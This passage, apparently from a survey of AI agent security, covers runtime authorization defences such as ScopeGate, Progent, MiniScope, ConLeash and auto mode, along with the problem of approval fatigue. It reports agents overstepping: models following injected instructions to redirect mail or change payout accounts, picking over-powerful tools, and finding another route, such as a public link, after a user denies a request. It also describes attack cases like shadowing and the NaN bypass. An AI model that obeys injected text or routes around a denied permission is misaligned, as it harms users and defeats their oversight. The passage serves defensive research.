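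Both versions were equally accurate, giving the correct final answer to 95% of the queries where apps worked together. That is better than the results for ACE and CaMeL, probably because IsolateGPT's models can still change their plans after reading one another's answers. This ability also lets an attacker's text travel between spokes.

The timings also exclude the time users would spend answering permission requests, because the researchers approved every request automatically. When one spoke uses another, IsolateGPT shows up to three consent dialogs, one each for the function, the request and the answer. The briefing needs both the calendar and the files, which makes six dialogs, plus a seventh before the mail is sent. Users can avoid some of these by granting a standing permission, but the hub would then pass on later messages of that kind without a dialog, including any prompted by a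 stranger's invitation.

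## Checking each call and asking the user

Even when extensions run in separate contexts, someone has to decide whether each request between them goes through, and in IsolateGPT that is usually the user. In an ordinary shared context, a runtime can similarly examine every tool call the model writes, then execute it, refuse it or ask the user. This targets premise 4 of the argument, that nothing checks whose text prompted a call. However, most of these checks test whether the call itself is acceptable and don't try to find out whose text prompted it.

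### Tool exposure and per-call authorization

A runtime has to determine which tools the model can use (tool exposure) and whether to allow a particular call, with its particular values, at that moment (per-call authorization). A customer service agent may need a refund tool, but it shouldn't necessarily be allowed to refund $5,000 to an account number from an email it has just read. Checking the format of the arguments won't catch a fraudulent refund, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as a customer's.

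In June 2026, David Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, published *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit of three agent toolkits. He read specific versions of their public code to see whether they checked argument values after the model made a call and before the call ran. All three let developers choose which tools to expose, but none checked the values by default.

- **LangChain and LangGraph**, related frameworks for building agents, find the tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can add a step where a person approves calls.
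- **LlamaIndex**, another framework, checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments.
- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, limits the kinds of action an agent can take. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount and customer the model has supplied.

These findings are about defaults, so a careful developer may have added the missing check. Stripe's own servers may also apply checks that the audit didn't cover.

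Without such a check, whether a call goes ahead depends on the model's judgment. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists relying on that judgment as a common mistake in its guidance on agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with injections that presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the flagship models in 19%.

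### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and contains no language model. It compares each call with a policy that the agent's operator has written:

1. If the policy doesn't list the tool, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. If the policy lists the permitted values for an argument and the call has a different value, it refuses.
3. If the tool moves money, it refuses unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
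4. Some tools require an idempotency key, a unique code that keeps a repeated request from taking effect twice. If the key is missing, it refuses.
5. It allows calls that pass all these tests. If an error occurs at any point, it refuses.

In the main example, an agent can change the bank account that receives a shop's payouts. The model wrote a call to `update_payout_account` with the value `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's default code ran the tool and changed the account in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate blocked the same call at step 2 because its policy listed only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

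An early version had a bug at step 3. It refused amounts greater than the ceiling but accepted the special value NaN ("not a number"), which isn't greater than anything.

After Mellafe Zuvic fixed this, none of 48 prepared attempts to get past ScopeGate succeeded. He also ran an attacking model for 40 rounds and showed it the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. In another test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls. These tests are small, and their designer also built ScopeGate, but they are decent evidence that it compares values correctly. Keeping the list right is harder. For example, when a shop really does change banks, someone needs to update the policy first.

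### Progent

A fixed list works for payouts because the right account rarely changes, but an assistant that writes to different people every day needs a new list for each task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the list. Each rule on it names a tool and can restrict its arguments, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows.

Their example begins with a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

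1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list requests a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes rules for reading mail, looking up the account and posting. These allow new calls, so someone has to approve them.
3. The lookup returns the account name, `alice`. The policy model restricts posting to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect immediately.
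4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending mail, so the call fails. If the email also tricks the policy model into proposing such a rule, the proposal needs approval.

Progent doesn't rely on the policy model to classify its own updates. An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

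A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The set of allowed calls can therefore never grow without approval.

Progent with GPT-4o cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another benchmark of simulated attacks, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the solver stopped nothing and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote. The initial policy without updates cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. That rate fell to zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this person had few to review.

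### MiniScope

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate what a task needs instead of asking a model. They start from the services' public documentation, which lists the methods each OAuth scope allows. The agent submits a plan of the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then selects scopes to minimize

Σ<sub>v</sub> cost(v) · x<sub>v</sub>,

where x<sub>v</sub> is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and every planned call must have at least one selected scope that allows it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. The calculation has to consider the whole plan, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods work with more than one scope. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest set.

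The user then approves any scopes the agent doesn't already have. Suppose the user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for full access to Gmail, which is suspicious for a simple reply.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the calculation to connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 were enough. It could modify and delete mail, although the interface advertised only reading. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to running time, excluding the time users spend on approvals. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

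However, *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another, so "least privilege" may not have a single answer. MiniScope uses weights to choose among these sets, and by default it gives a method that deletes mail the same weight as one that lists folders.

MiniScope also doesn't check a call's arguments within a scope the user has granted. Once the agent has permission to send mail, it can send to anyone, so MiniScope would not stop the stranger from redirecting the briefing, though Progent and ScopeGate could.

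### Keeping attackers out of the policy

A list of approved recipients is useless if the stranger can add an address to it. If a model reads the invitation and then writes the list, the invitation can influence both the call and the check. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bars any policy content that comes from a model, even if the model produced it in advance. This is safe, but people must write every policy by hand.

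Systems that do use a model to set permissions restrict what it reads beforehand. Progent's initial policy comes from the user's request and the list of tools. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents in which a model predicts what permissions a task will need before any repository text or tool output is available. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into an upper limit on permissions for the whole task.

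Updates are riskier because the policy model must read tool results to write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results could lead Progent to loosen its policy. The solver detects such a change, but someone still has to refuse it. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update step, again with automatic approval, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

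Third-party extensions add a problem that those tests don't cover. Progent's policy model reads the tool descriptions at the start, and Shi and colleagues assume they are trustworthy. If the policy model follows the false rule in a shadowing attack, it may add the attacker's address to the approved list.

Honest descriptions can be hard to interpret too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a model to sort tools into categories such as deleting or spending, based on their names, descriptions and argument formats. When a simulated user banned a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in it, even though nobody had tampered with their descriptions.

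### What a check on one call can detect

Suppose the policy for the briefing allows mail only to the colleague. The table shows how a check on the recipient handles four messages.

| Message | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential document | Address from the invitation | refused |
| Correct briefing | Colleague | sent |
| Briefing with passages from the confidential document | Colleague | sent |
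| Briefing with the stranger's insults | Colleague | sent |

The check stops the theft, the worst of the four outcomes, without any information about where the address came from. But it can't distinguish the last three messages, because each is a call to the same tool with the same address and some text. Progent's example has the same gap, since its rule fixes the Slack recipient as `alice` but allows any message.

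If the agent attaches the confidential document as a file, a rule can forbid the call because the file's name is one of its arguments. The rule no longer works once the model has copied or paraphrased the document in the message body. Surapani and colleagues conclude that deciding on a call requires a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where the content came from. The origin labels in systems such as FIDES provide the second record.

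A model that checks calls could read the whole conversation to work out where everything came from, but then an attacker's text could mislead it too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a compromise in which a second model reviews riskier calls in place of the user. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations. An instruction in an invitation therefore can't reach it directly, although text that the agent copies into a call still can. Anthropic accepts that this model can't tell where a value came from if the user never mentioned it. A label would help, because it can record that an address came from the invitation without exposing the checker to the invitation's text.

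### Separate approvals and "always allow"

The user in the example approved one extension that reads documents and another that sends mail. With 200 documents and 50 contacts, those two approvals let the agent send any document to any contact, which makes 10,000 possible transfers, and the user may not have considered any of them. A user can reasonably allow the agent to read documents and send mail but still not want it to send a particular document to a particular person.

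Products differ in whether the agent asks that last question. When Zhu and colleagues compared products in December 2025, Claude asked before each call to a server the user had added, and showed the function and its arguments. Codex asked only about riskier actions, such as using the network. Ready-made connectors for services like Gmail asked once, when the user connected them.

Once a user picks "always allow" for a tool, the product stops asking about later calls that it would otherwise have checked. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is answering a product inquiry. It asks to search a sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, picks "always allow". Later, the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home folder and sends what it finds with a mail tool that is also approved. No prompt appears, because each approval covers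 every call to a tool, whatever the arguments. Some products let users limit the approval to one project, but this only restricts when the agent can use the tool without asking. The tool can still reach files outside the project.

Their alternative, ConLeash, offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the sales folder. It describes each call by what it reads, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does. An approval covers later calls only if they stay within its limits on all four. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so it can enforce rules such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients".

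The researchers replayed 50 work sessions from six developers and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them. "Always allow" caught none by definition, because an approval for any arguments sets no limits to exceed. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless. A language model first has to classify each call, which took 4.7 seconds, and checking the policy then took about 8 milliseconds. ConLeash assumes that servers aren't malicious.

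Users seemed to like the narrower choices. In a study, 16 participants chose a limited "always allow" for 46% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13% for the unlimited version in an ordinary interface.

### Approval fatigue

Before that study, 13 of the 16 participants reported using "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe.

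Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. In a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They might have been more careful with their own files, and Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026. Even so, the gap is large enough that prompting for every command looks like a poor safeguard for most users.

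Some prompts contain too little information for even an attentive user to judge the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The agent ran with automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt didn't give the user enough information in 31. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything.

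In an earlier evaluation, auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. Anthropic said that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### When a prompt informs the user

People don't necessarily judge prompts better when they see fewer of them. In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

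| How the agent got permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so its 53.9% reflects what people did when asked. Participants who set rules mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules), then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

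The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, so clear wording wasn't enough either. They apparently didn't include a warning that the action went beyond the user's request. A runtime that compares calls with the request, as auto mode does, could add one.

There is still a good case for asking before consequential actions, because a message to the wrong person is hard to take back, whereas an unnecessary search usually does little damage. Asking only about sending, paying and deleting also saves the user's attention for decisions that matter. People do refuse some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. AWS recommends human review of high-risk changes, and Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

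For the briefing, one prompt just before sending could be enough if it shows the real recipient and the whole message, and marks the passages that come from the confidential document or the stranger. The runtime should build this prompt from the actual call, because a model that has read the invitation could leave the important part out of its summary. The runtime should then send exactly what the user approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action.

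Agents often look for another way to finish a task after the user denies a request. If the user refuses to let the agent mail the confidential document, the agent might create a public link to it instead. The runtime then has to recognize that the link would also share the document, even though the call goes to a different extension.
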